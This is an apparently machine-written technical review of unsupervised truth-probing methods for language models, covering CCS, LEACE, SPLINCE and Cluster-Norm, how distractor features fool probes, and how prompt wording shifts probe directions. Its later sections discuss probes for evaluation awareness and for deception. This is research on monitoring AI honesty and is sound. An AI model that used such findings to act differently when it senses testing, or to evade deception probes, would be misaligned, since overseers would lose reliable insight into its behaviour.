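Suppose the answer-word vector s is (4, 0), the truth vector t is (0, 2), and p is 0.9. The estimated nuisance direction is s + 0.8t = (4, 1.6), whose squared length is 18.56. Projecting it out leaves 16/18.56, or 86%, of the squared length of t. If s is (1, 0) instead, the estimated direction is (1, 1.6), which has a larger truth component than answer-word component, and projecting it out leaves only 28%.

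The truth gap has a length of 2 in every row of this table:

| Length of s | Angle between s and t | Label share p | Share of t's squared length left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90° | 0.9 | 98% |
| 4 | 90° | 0.9 | 86% |
| 1 | 90° | 0.9 | 28% |
| 4 | 60° | 0.5 | 75% |
| 4 | 30° | 0.5 | 25% |
| 4 | 0° | 0.5 | 0% |
| 4 | 60° | 0.9 | 48% |
| 4 | 60° | 0.1 | 99% |

If the activations also had noise with a variance of 1 in every direction, LEACE would leave nearly the same shares in the two right-angle examples above, 87% and 29%. In the balanced case at 60°, it would leave 80% instead of 75%.

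Balanced labels protect t under subtraction but not under projection. At p = 0.5 the estimated direction is exactly s, but projecting it out also removes any part of t that lies along s. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) state in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that projecting out one direction leaves 1 − ρ² of another's squared length, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. They tested the extreme case in 30 small networks that store two features, A and B, in opposite directions along one axis. Erasing B with LEACE raised the average squared error for A from 0.020 to 0.044. We don't know how close s and t typically are in language models, but some overlap seems plausible because "Yes" and truth both involve affirmation.

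When s and t are not at right angles, it also matters which answer is more common. The last two rows of the table have equally strong imbalances, but the estimated direction leans towards t when most answers are "Yes" and away from t when most are "No". Subtraction does equal harm in both cases.

Projection doesn't avoid the losses that subtraction causes. Write t′ for what remains of t. Because the projection sends s + (2p − 1)t to zero, it turns s into −(2p − 1)t′. The pair differences, apart from noise, then become

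"Yes" questions: 2(1 − p) t′

"No" questions: −2p t′

The remainders are the same as after subtraction, except that t′ replaces t. At p = 0.9, subtraction leaves 36% of the variance that truth has with balanced labels. If s and t are at right angles, projection leaves 31% when |s| is 4 and 10% when |s| is 1. If the researcher later switches to balanced data and computes new group means, subtraction leaves all of t, but the stored projection still leaves only t′.

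However, projection can do better than subtraction when the answer word has a stronger effect in some questions than in others. Suppose s has a length of 12.5 in half the questions and 7.5 in the rest, always in the same direction and at right angles to t, and the labels are balanced. Subtraction leaves an offset of ±2.5, whose variance of 6.25 exceeds the truth signal's variance of 4, so the top-component method would choose this distractor. Projecting out s removes the distractor and leaves t intact. At p = 0.9, the average offset of 10 is large enough that projection would still leave 98% of t, as in the first row of the table. When s is large, overlap between s and t is therefore a greater risk to t′ than unbalanced labels, although imbalance still reduces the variance available to a probe in training.

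### What happens when the unwanted feature is related to the task

Linear erasure often removes little useful information. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) reports that erasing a document's language made it easier to match summaries of the same Swiss court case across languages, except in one search that was already perfect. Matched summaries are well suited to erasure because each language covers the same cases, so the difference between the languages' means should contain little of the cases' content.

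*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a classifier trained to detect an unwanted concept may also use features of the main task, even if the concept's own features already predict it perfectly. This happens when the task features help separate the examples closest to the decision boundary, because a classifier that maximizes its margin can use them to widen it. INLP then deletes a direction that points partly towards the task features.

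To test this, Kumar and colleagues started with task classifiers that did not use the concept, so perfect removal would have changed nothing. In one dataset, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". They varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed. INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of agreement except the lowest, where the labels were unrelated. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

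Stopping the removal early was not a safe fix. On artificial sentences where the labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh step. By then, changing the concept in a sentence shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before the removal began.

In contrast pairs, the answer word agrees with the truth at a rate equal to the label share p. LEACE should do less damage here than Kumar and colleagues found in their experiments, since it deletes only one direction for two answer words. They also kept the task classifiers fixed in their main tests, and retraining a classifier might have recovered some of the loss.

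Even a single, optimal erasure involves a tradeoff when the task and the unwanted feature are related. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a map that equalizes the feature's group means must then either remove the linear task signal or leave the feature linearly detectable among examples with the same task label. In contrast pairs at p = 0.9, if some truth gap t′ survives, the true statements ending in "Yes" lie 0.8t′ below the true statements ending in "No", so a probe along t′ would score the "Yes" statements lower.

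He and colleagues measured this loss on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a pneumothorax (air around a lung, which can make it collapse), and the feature to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. Contrast pairs have nearly the same proportions at p = 0.88, when 88% of "Yes" texts and 12% of "No" texts are true.

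| Activations | AUROC of a linear probe for pneumothorax |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 |
| After LEACE | 0.731 |
| After LEACE within each diagnosis | 0.865 |

The version in the last row removes the differences between images with and without a tube separately for patients with and without the condition, so fitting it requires the diagnosis for every image. A small neural network lost only 0.021 after ordinary LEACE, so most of the information was still there in nonlinear form.

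A contrast-pair probe would probably lose less than this linear probe. About 73% of the loss came from comparing images with a tube to images without one, where the erasure had shifted one group relative to the other. Such a shift doesn't affect how a contrast-pair probe ranks questions, because it changes every pair difference by the same amount. The loss also depends strongly on how closely the two labels are related. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, most only weakly related, the part of the loss due to comparisons between groups averaged between 0.011 and 0.014.

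### Limits of perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) sets a stricter goal than LEACE, which is that no classifier of any kind can recover the concept. In information theory, this means zero mutual information between the erased concept A and the new representation. The most information about the original representation X that can then survive is

H(X | A)

which is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who already knows A. The result assumes that X has finitely many possible values and that each value determines the concept.

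Suppose an activation contained only the answer word and whether the statement is true. Perfectly erasing the answer word could leave at most 1 bit of information with balanced labels, 0.47 bits at p = 0.9, 0.08 bits at p = 0.99 and nothing at p = 1. Real activations contain much more than these two facts, so the total that survives could be far larger without including more about truth. Subtraction and LEACE only equalize means, so they aren't bound by this limit, but they also don't guarantee that a nonlinear probe can't detect the answer word.

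### Preserving the task direction requires task labels

Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) try to protect the task explicitly in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Their method, SPLINCE (also called SPLICE), looks for the smallest change to the activations that satisfies two conditions:

P Σ_xz = 0  and  P Σ_xy = Σ_xy

Σ_xz is the covariance of the activations with the unwanted concept z, and Σ_xy is their covariance with the task label y. The condition PΣ_xz = 0 means that the projection P hides the concept from linear classifiers, as LEACE does. The condition PΣ_xy = Σ_xy means that P keeps the covariance with the task label unchanged.

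One test of SPLINCE used sentences about professions, where a language model chooses between "he" and "she". The aim was to remove stereotypes (plumbers are men) but keep facts (a waitress is a woman). The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype or factual score multiplies the odds of "he", so 1 means no effect.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
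|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods nearly eliminate the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE keeps the most factual information. However, SPLINCE raises the factual effect well above its original level in Llama 2 and leaves it below that level in Llama 3, so preserving the covariance does not preserve the model's behaviour exactly.

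Holsteg and colleagues also prove that the advantage disappears after retraining an unregularized linear classifier on the edited activations. SPLINCE, LEACE and SAL delete the same directions, so the retrained classifiers make identical predictions. The proof covers supervised classifiers whose loss has a single best solution. It doesn't cover the top-component method or CCS, which depend on each direction's variance, so the choice of eraser could still affect them.

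For a truth probe, y would be the truth of each statement, which an unsupervised method doesn't have. If researchers used a probe's guesses instead, SPLINCE would protect whatever that probe detects, even if it is a distractor. The erasure within each diagnosis also needs task labels, as does a refinement of INLP in which Ravfogel and colleagues train each classifier on examples from a single task class. Biologists likewise need group labels to protect a known group during batch correction.

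Labels would not fully solve the problem either. When most answers are "Yes", most true statements end in "Yes", so the difference between the average true and average false activations is t + (2p − 1)s. With |s| = 4, |t| = 2, s and t orthogonal, and p = 0.9, SPLINCE would have to delete s + 0.8t and keep t + 0.8s. The cosine ρ between these directions is 0.984. Samanta and colleagues prove that a linear map that deletes one direction and keeps another must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 5.6 here. Such a map could greatly amplify noise. At p = 1, the two directions are identical, so no map can delete one and keep the other.

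### VINC-S

EleutherAI extended the top-component method in VINC-S, which stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The team wrote each question in several paraphrases, then used LEACE to erase information from the contrast pairs' activations about which answer each text contained and which paraphrase it came from. VINC-S then searches for a direction along which scores vary widely between questions, are similar for paraphrases of the same statement, and are opposite for the two texts of a pair. An optional term uses labeled examples to separate true from false. The best direction is the top eigenvector of a single matrix, so the method needs no random starting points. An earlier version, VINC, is the default probe in the software package by Laurito and colleagues.

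EleutherAI tested VINC-S on Quirky Models, a benchmark of 12 tasks. The benchmark's language models have learned to answer truthfully when "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. The team trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on harder ones with "Bob", where a useful probe should identify the true answer even though the model's answer is wrong.

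| Probe | AUROC on hard "Bob" questions, averaged over layers |
|---|---|
| VINC-S, best settings | 0.648 |
| Difference between the means of true and false statements | 0.630 |
| Equal weight on variance and opposite scores (top-component method) | 0.611 |

The best version of VINC-S beats the simple difference in means by only 0.018, and the team picked its settings after seeing the results, which gave it an advantage. EleutherAI calls the empirical work "largely unsuccessful" and found no evidence that any method generalized predictably better. The team also used labeled examples to choose the sign of each probe, so even the versions without the supervision term were not fully unsupervised.

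The scores may be low partly because the team read the activations at the appended answer, while the models had learned their quirks from prompts that ended before the answer. The comparisons also don't show whether the erasure raised or lowered the scores, because EleutherAI varied the terms of the objective but reported no results without LEACE.

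## Does normalizing within clusters remove distractors without removing truth?

Subtracting the group means removes only the average effect of the answer word. Any other difference between the two texts of a pair remains if it points one way for some questions and the opposite way for others. Truth is one such difference, but a dataset can contain many others.

### Why a low CCS loss is not evidence of truth

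Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove two theorems about this. The first is that for any yes/no feature of the questions, some probe reaches zero CCS loss by sorting the questions according to that feature. The feature could be whether a question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, and let the probe output

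p⁺ = h  and  p⁻ = 1 − h

One text in each pair gets a 1 and the other a 0, so both CCS losses are zero. The probe's score for each question is ½(h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h, which is the feature itself.

The second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to give any desired list of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the desired one, the new probe replaces both outputs with 1 minus their value, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. This reverses the answer but keeps the sum of the outputs equally far from 1. The proof uses a corrected confidence loss that treats outputs near 1 and near 0 alike. The original loss rewards only outputs near 0, so a probe that had to give every text the same output would have the lowest loss at 0.4.

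These theorems don't show that training finds such a probe, or that such a probe could be linear. If the activations have more dimensions than there are texts, a linear probe can fit almost any sorting of its training questions, but it will usually fail on new ones. To work on new questions, it needs a feature that the model represents along some direction. The model is unlikely to represent the number of letters this way, but other features are more plausible.

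### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues added distractors to the prompts to see which features the probes find in practice. They tested CCS, the top-component method and k-means, which splits the pair differences into two clusters. They used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They balanced the correct answers so that label imbalance would not affect the results. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss.

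In the first experiment, a random half of the film-review prompts had "Banana" after the answer, and the other half had "Shed". On Chinchilla, all three methods fell to about 50% accuracy at judging the reviews. The top-component method and k-means mostly sorted them by the last word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS runs did so with 100% accuracy.

When the task was to choose between two topics for a text, the correct choice remained the strongest contrast in Chinchilla even with the random-word distractor, so the top-component method and k-means still did well. CCS found either the correct choice or the random word, depending on the seed. The distractor affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than Chinchilla, though some CCS runs on T5-FLAN-XXL still found the random word.

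The second experiment used a more natural distractor. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A single mention of her view was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but several were needed for T5-FLAN-XXL. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may be detecting whether the word attributed to Alice matches the appended answer, rather than tracking an opinion.

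### How a shared word gets into the difference

A probe can find "Banana", which is puzzling because the word ends both texts of a pair and should cancel in their difference. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both texts the same output, which the consistency loss penalizes heavily.

Laurito and colleagues explain this by supposing that the model also represents the combination of the last word and the answer word, along a separate direction. Their example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. In the table, the combination is −1 when exactly one of "Yes" and "Banana" is present and +1 otherwise.

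| Text or difference | Answer word | Last word | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. Banana" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "No. Banana" | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Difference for a Banana pair | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| "Yes. Shed" | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| "No. Shed" | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference for a Shed pair | +2 | 0 | −2 |

The last word cancels. The answer word adds the same +2 to every difference, so subtracting the group mean removes it. But the combination of the two words adds +2 to the Banana pairs and −2 to the Shed pairs, which average zero, so the subtraction leaves them unchanged. A probe along this direction gives the two texts of each pair opposite scores, satisfies both CCS losses, and sorts the questions by their last word.

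Laurito and colleagues cite evidence that language models do represent such combinations, even of unrelated features. These combinations can arise without the model computing them for any purpose. If the answer word shifts activations by slightly different amounts before "Banana" and "Shed", the subtraction leaves the same distractor as when the offset varies between prompts.

Truth has the same structure, because for film reviews it is a combination of the sentiment and the answer word. A rule that removed every combination involving the answer word would therefore also remove truth.

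A better measure of consistency would not solve this problem. Schouten and Bloem propose favouring directions along which the sum of a pair's activations varies little compared with the activations themselves. A small but consistent contrast can then rank above a large but inconsistent one. In the table, however, the combination sums to exactly zero in every pair, so truth could at best match its consistency.

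### Cluster-Norm step by step

Laurito and colleagues developed Cluster-Norm to remove such distractors by giving each kind of prompt its own group means:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair.
2. Sort these averages into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions in the data and does not need to know the number of clusters in advance. Each cluster must contain at least five pairs.
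3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "Yes" activations from each of them and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for "No".
4. Train one probe on the normalized pairs from all clusters.
5. Test it on new pairs with ordinary normalization, which uses one "Yes" mean and one "No" mean for the whole test set.

Averaging each pair is meant to protect the truth signal, since the effects of the answer word and of truth should both cancel. The clusters should then depend only on features the two texts share, such as the last word. The test uses ordinary normalization because new data may not fit the old clusters.

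For example, suppose truth adds or subtracts 2 along one direction of the pair difference. The answer word adds 10 along the same direction. It also adds 3 along a second direction in Banana pairs and subtracts 3 along it in Shed pairs.

| Last word | Correct answer | Raw difference | Ordinary normalization | Normalization within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Yes | (12, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 0) |
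| Banana | No | (8, 3) | (−2, 3) | (−2, 0) |
| Shed | Yes | (12, −3) | (2, −3) | (2, 0) |
| Shed | No | (8, −3) | (−2, −3) | (−2, 0) |

For simplicity, the table leaves out the division by the standard deviation. After ordinary normalization, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 9, so the top component sorts the pairs by their last word. Normalizing within clusters leaves only the truth signal. The distractor returns in the test data, but a probe that has learned the first direction ignores it. This would not work if the last word changed the answer word's effect along the truth direction, because the test scores would then mix the effects of both words.

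### Results on Mistral-7B and other models

Laurito and colleagues repeated the two film-review experiments, mainly with Mistral-7B, which is a tenth the size of Chinchilla. The table shows the average accuracy at judging the reviews.

| Probe | Normalization | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Ordinary | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS | Within clusters | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Top component | Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.68 |
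| Top component | Within clusters | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Supervised probe | Not applicable | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Cluster-Norm clearly works when the distractors are random words. The accuracy of both methods rises from chance to around 0.8, and the top component now separates positive reviews from negative ones instead of separating the last words.

The results with Alice's opinion are harder to interpret. CCS improves by 0.21, but the top component improves by only 0.01. Laurito and colleagues attribute the CCS gain to removing her opinion. Yet they report that with ordinary normalization, her opinion influenced only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B, while most of the probes predicted the sentiment at about chance level. So removing her opinion cannot explain the whole improvement. The clustering may also have removed other contrasts that were misleading CCS.

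In tests on six models, Cluster-Norm usually did better than ordinary normalization. The improvement was smaller when the distractor was Alice's opinion than when it was random words. Phi-2 did worse with Cluster-Norm in the Alice experiment, which Laurito and colleagues suggest may be because it is a less capable model.

Cluster-Norm was also tested with three wordings of the instructions for CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions. It changed the average accuracy by no more than 0.01 for any wording. The prompts contained no added distractor, so Cluster-Norm had little to remove, and it did not noticeably damage the truth signal.

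Laurito and colleagues only partly replicated the original findings. Random words misled the probes as before, but Alice's stated opinion had a weaker effect. A third experiment did not replicate at all. Its prompt never gives Alice's opinion on the text in question, but worked examples show that she avoids the answer "company" because she dislikes capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues had found that nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's answer for texts about companies. On Mistral-7B, none of the probes did, and the top component was 100% accurate on these texts.

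Laurito and colleagues think the difference in model size is the most likely reason. Yet when they simply prompted Mistral-7B for an answer, Alice's bias reduced its accuracy on texts about companies from 0.96 to 0.39. A feature can therefore strongly influence a model's output without being a prominent contrast in the probed layer.

### When the questions in a cluster share an answer

Cluster-Norm assumes that a pair's average contains no information about truth. Laurito and colleagues write that this seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation. Averaging should cancel the truth of the two completed statements, but it may still leave information about the correct answer to the question. Both texts contain the same review, so their average can encode its sentiment, which determines whether "Yes" or "No" is correct.

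If the clusters follow sentiment, the answers are unbalanced within each cluster even though they are balanced overall. Suppose two clusters of equal size have label shares p of 0.9 and 0.1. The overall share is ½, so ordinary subtraction preserves all the variance along the truth gap t. Subtracting within clusters multiplies that variance by 4p(1 − p) in each cluster, which leaves 36% of it in both.

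| Label shares in the two clusters | Truth variance left by ordinary subtraction | Truth variance left by subtraction within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 100% | 36% |
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, sentiment defines the clusters, as "Banana" and "Shed" did earlier. Cluster-Norm removes any combination of the answer word with the feature that defines the clusters, so here it removes truth, which is the combination of the answer word with sentiment.

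At shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the 10% of questions with their cluster's rarer answer account for 90% of the remaining variance. In the first cluster, "Yes" questions keep only 0.2t, while the rarer "No" questions keep −1.8t. In the second cluster, "Yes" questions are rarer and keep the larger amount. The questions with rarer answers might be sarcastic or mixed reviews, which are probably harder for the model to classify. If so, its truth gap for them is smaller, and less than 36% would remain.

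Small clusters, like small batches, also lose some truth signal by chance. If clusters of five pairs form without regard to the answers, and half of all answers are "Yes", subtracting each cluster's mean leaves 80% of the signal's variance on average.

Normalizing within clusters could easily go wrong on film reviews, since sentiment is a prominent feature of the text. If the clusters had been purely favourable and purely hostile, probes trained on them should have performed at chance, and the results on Mistral-7B make that unlikely. Cluster-Norm also tended to do better than ordinary normalization on unmodified reviews across the six models.

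But these results do not rule out a substantial partial loss. A probe can still find the direction of t from 36% of its variance if no other contrast is stronger, and ordinary normalization of balanced test data then restores the cut-off. Accuracy could therefore stay high even after most of the training signal was lost. Phi-2's weak result might mean that too little signal was left, but it could also mean that the model is less capable, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. The label share in each cluster would be more informative.

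The random-word experiment is also an especially easy test of normalizing within clusters. The words come at the end of the text, where the researchers read the activations, so they probably determine the clusters. Because the researchers assigned the words at random, each of those clusters would contain about as many positive reviews as negative ones.

Real distractors are often correlated with the answer. In the experiments, Alice's opinion was random, but a real expert would usually be right. If Alice were right 90% of the time about a balanced set of reviews, clusters based on her opinion would have label shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and removing her influence would also remove 64% of the variance along t. If she were always right, Cluster-Norm would remove a two-valued truth signal along with her opinion. Without the clustering, though, a probe might learn to predict Alice's opinion, and would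 then fail on the reviews she got wrong.

### Distractors in more realistic data

Canavan and colleagues tested less artificial distractors on Llama 3.1 8B. They showed the model a mathematics problem with two solutions, one right and one wrong, and asked whether the first was more correct than the second. They then added a distractor that favoured or marked a randomly chosen solution.

| Distractor | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
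|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one solution's answer | Falls by more than 10 percentage points |
| One solution has extra or altered punctuation | Stays within 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Stays within 2 points |

They suggest that the professor's opinion does the most harm because it is the most salient of the three to the model. A distractor present in every prompt therefore does not always dominate.

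Some datasets already contain a strong distractor. Canavan and colleagues used political statements from a fact-checking website, with unrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method predicted leaning better than correctness when the prompt asked about leaning, and nearly every method still did when the prompt asked about correctness. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components. Methods that rely on prompting alone also failed, so activation normalization cannot be the only cause.

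Canavan and colleagues also tried Cluster-Norm on the mathematics problems with the professor's opinion. It did not appreciably improve either CCS or the top-component method.

One possible reason is that the clusters did not match the distractor. "Banana" is the same word in the same place in half of the prompts, so the pair averages can easily form two groups. The professor's answer is a different number for each problem, and its only link to the first or second solution is that it matches that solution's result. The averages may instead have clustered by the subject or wording of the problem. Each cluster would then contain prompts where the professor's answer matches the first solution and prompts where it matches the second, so normalizing within the cluster would leave the distractor in place.

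Cluster-Norm targets features that are prominent in the average of a pair, but the features that distract a probe are prominent in the difference. A feature can be strong in one and weak in the other. Political leaning might be a better target than the professor's opinion, because it is a property of the statement, which both texts of a pair contain in full. Leaning is also unrelated to correctness in this dataset, so clusters based on leaning alone would preserve the truth signal, though clusters based on topic might not if most statements on some topics were false.

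## Is variation between prompts always a nuisance?

Burns and colleagues subtracted the group means separately for each prompt template, the fixed wording around a question. This fully removes the effect of the wording only if a template shifts activations without changing the truth gap, and some differences in wording do seem to change that gap.

### Main effects and interactions

Under one template, the activation of a completed text is, apart from noise,

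a = m ± ½s ± ½t

The first sign is plus for texts ending in "Yes", and the second is plus for true texts. The vector m is the average activation under that template. If the labels are balanced, subtracting the template's own group means leaves ±½t.

If a template changes m, all its activations shift equally, which statisticians call a main effect. If it changes t, the effect of truth depends on the wording, which is an interaction. Subtracting the means separately for each template removes the main effect and any change in the answer-token offset s, but not a change in t.

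For example, suppose two templates have truth gaps t₁ = (1.66, 1.12) and t₂ = (1.66, −1.12), each of length 2 and 68° apart, and answer-token offsets (10, 0) and (6, 0). Taking the difference within each pair already cancels m.

| Template | Correct answer | Raw difference | After subtracting the template's means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | (11.66, 1.12) | (1.66, 1.12) |
| 1 | No | (8.34, −1.12) | (−1.66, −1.12) |
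| 2 | Yes | (7.66, −1.12) | (1.66, −1.12) |
| 2 | No | (4.34, 1.12) | (−1.66, 1.12) |

The offsets are gone, but the second number is still positive for "Yes" questions under one template and negative under the other. The average of the two truth gaps is (1.66, 0), which is about 83% as long as either gap, since cos 34° ≈ 0.83. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, probes would have these accuracies:

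| Probe direction | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 98% | 77% |
| t₂ | 77% | 98% |
| Average of t₁ and t₂ | 95% | 95% |

Averaging does little harm here. With many templates, each at 68° to all the others, the average gap would shrink towards 61% of each template's own gap, and accuracy would fall towards 89%.

We can also write any two gaps as t₁ = g + h and t₂ = g − h, where g is the part the templates share and h is the part that reverses sign between them. In the example, the pooled differences have a variance of 2.75 along g and 1.25 along h, so the top-component method picks g. When the angle between the gaps is above 90°, h is longer than g and the method picks h. At 120°, the resulting probe would be about 96% accurate on one template and 4% accurate on the other.

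### Statements and their negations

Inserting "not" into a statement is a simple change of template. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compares statements about which country a city is in with their negated versions. Each dataset was centred on its own mean, which removes any constant shift caused by the word "not". In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, true and false statements still separated in opposite directions in the two datasets. The two directions were at right angles in somewhat later layers and lined up in layers after that.

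Marks and Tegmark suggest that two features could produce this pattern, truth and close association (such as that between "Beijing" and "China"). Association correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones, so truth would be g and association would be h. The angle between the two gaps then depends on which feature is stronger at a given layer.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler reached a similar conclusion in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). As Jayabahu summarizes it in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the statement is negated (its polarity). Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two.

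Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated that analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. If the two directions are at right angles, these figures put the gaps for plain and negated statements about 125° apart at layer 7 and 90° apart at layer 12, which fits the progression Marks and Tegmark saw.

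Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on plain statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. They ranked nearly every false statement above every true one, which a constant shift between plain and negated statements could not cause.

### Asking the model whether a statement is correct

Poulis and colleagues also tested a change of template that leaves the statement unchanged. They trained one set of probes on plain statements and another on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They centred the training activations for each probe and used activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model answered. They then compared the probes' directions and measured how much AUROC the plain-statement probes lost on the statements with the added text.

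| Task | Similarity of the two directions | Loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Low, with some directions almost at right angles | Sharp at particular layers for single facts |
| Counting cities in a list | Low in early and middle layers, higher in the last ones | Large throughout |
| Arithmetic | Low in early and middle layers, higher in the last ones | Moderate, and largest for single operations at layer 12 |

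The loss at layer 12 is not very informative, because the arithmetic probe's AUROC there was only about 0.65 even on arithmetic prompts.

The control experiments suggest that much of the rotation came from reading the activation at a point where the model is about to answer, and that the question was not the main cause. When the researchers kept the question but removed "Answer:", the directions lined up closely with those from plain statements. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Green table running bright.", similarity to the plain directions was again low in most layers, though higher than with a real question.

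Contrast pairs always contain an answer, so they do not involve a choice between a plain statement and an instructed prompt. More relevantly, Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained under differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other. This suggests that ordinary rewording of a question changes the truth gap much less than adding an answer cue does, although the study did not test contrast pairs.

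The instruction also affected how well the probes transferred to other tasks. At layer 25, probes trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred only weakly to factual recall when the prompts had no instruction, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when they had one. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly in transfer from counting to factual recall. A template can therefore make a probe more general, which someone who treats all templates as interchangeable would miss.

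### A low cosine does not prove that the truth gap changed

Trained probes can point in different directions even when the truth gap is the same. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain that the best linear probe is usually not the difference between the class means. For two bell-shaped classes with the same covariance Σ, it is

w = Σ⁻¹ × (mean of true texts − mean of false texts)

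which gives less weight to directions where texts of the same class vary a lot.

Suppose the truth gap, the difference between the means, is (1, 1) under both templates. Under the first template, the nuisance variation has a variance of 1 along the first axis and 100 along the second. Under the second template, these variances are swapped. The best probes are then proportional to (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1), and their cosine is only 0.02. The first probe also fails to transfer, with its AUROC falling from 0.76 on the first template to 0.53 on the second. Subtracting means would not help here either, but the problem would be the nuisance variation, since the truth gap is identical under both templates.

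The results of Poulis and colleagues therefore rule out a purely constant effect of the template, but they don't show how far the truth gap rotated. Comparing the differences between class means across templates would measure that rotation more directly. A cosine that accounts for the covariance is better for predicting transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis (2026)* reports that such a measure almost perfectly predicts how well truth probes transfer between domains (R² = 0.98).

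### Thirty-six ways to build one direction

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, varied the wording more systematically, but studied evaluation awareness, whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and put the same task texts inside each. Subtracting the ordinary framing's average activation from the evaluation framing's gives one direction per pair, or 36 per model.

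Directions computed from the same two framings but different halves of the task texts had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions computed from different combinations of framings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Sampling error in the task texts cannot explain this gap. All framings shared 27.3% of the variance in direction, while 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the ordinary one.

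These shares suggest that the 0.37 is an average over pairs of directions with different cosines. Two directions that share one framing should have a cosine of about 0.59 or 0.67. Two that share neither, and so come from entirely different wordings, should have a cosine of about 0.27, which is an angle of about 74°. The average over all combinations in the crossing is 0.375, very close to the measured 0.37.

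Noël then scored each direction by how well it separated test questions from real user requests. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in this score. The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the framings, so a researcher's choice of wording could make larger models appear either more or less aware of being tested. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as that between model and test items. Adding framings would therefore make comparisons between models much more reliable, while adding items would hardly help. Four models are too few to estimate these shares of variance precisely. The shares differed in two other model families, though the model's share remained small.

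Noël's results bear on truth only through an imperfect analogy of method. The task text is the same on both sides of each comparison, so Noël's directions consist entirely of differences between the main effects of framings. They resemble the answer-token offset s of a contrast pair more than its truth gap t. A corresponding study of truth would compute the gap between true and false texts within each framing. The 68° in the earlier example is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of how far truth gaps differ between templates.

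The same caution applies to deception probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to distinguish an instruction to be honest from an instruction to deceive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer. These probes also learn a contrast between two prompts, so their strong dependence on wording is unsurprising.

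### One truth representation or several?

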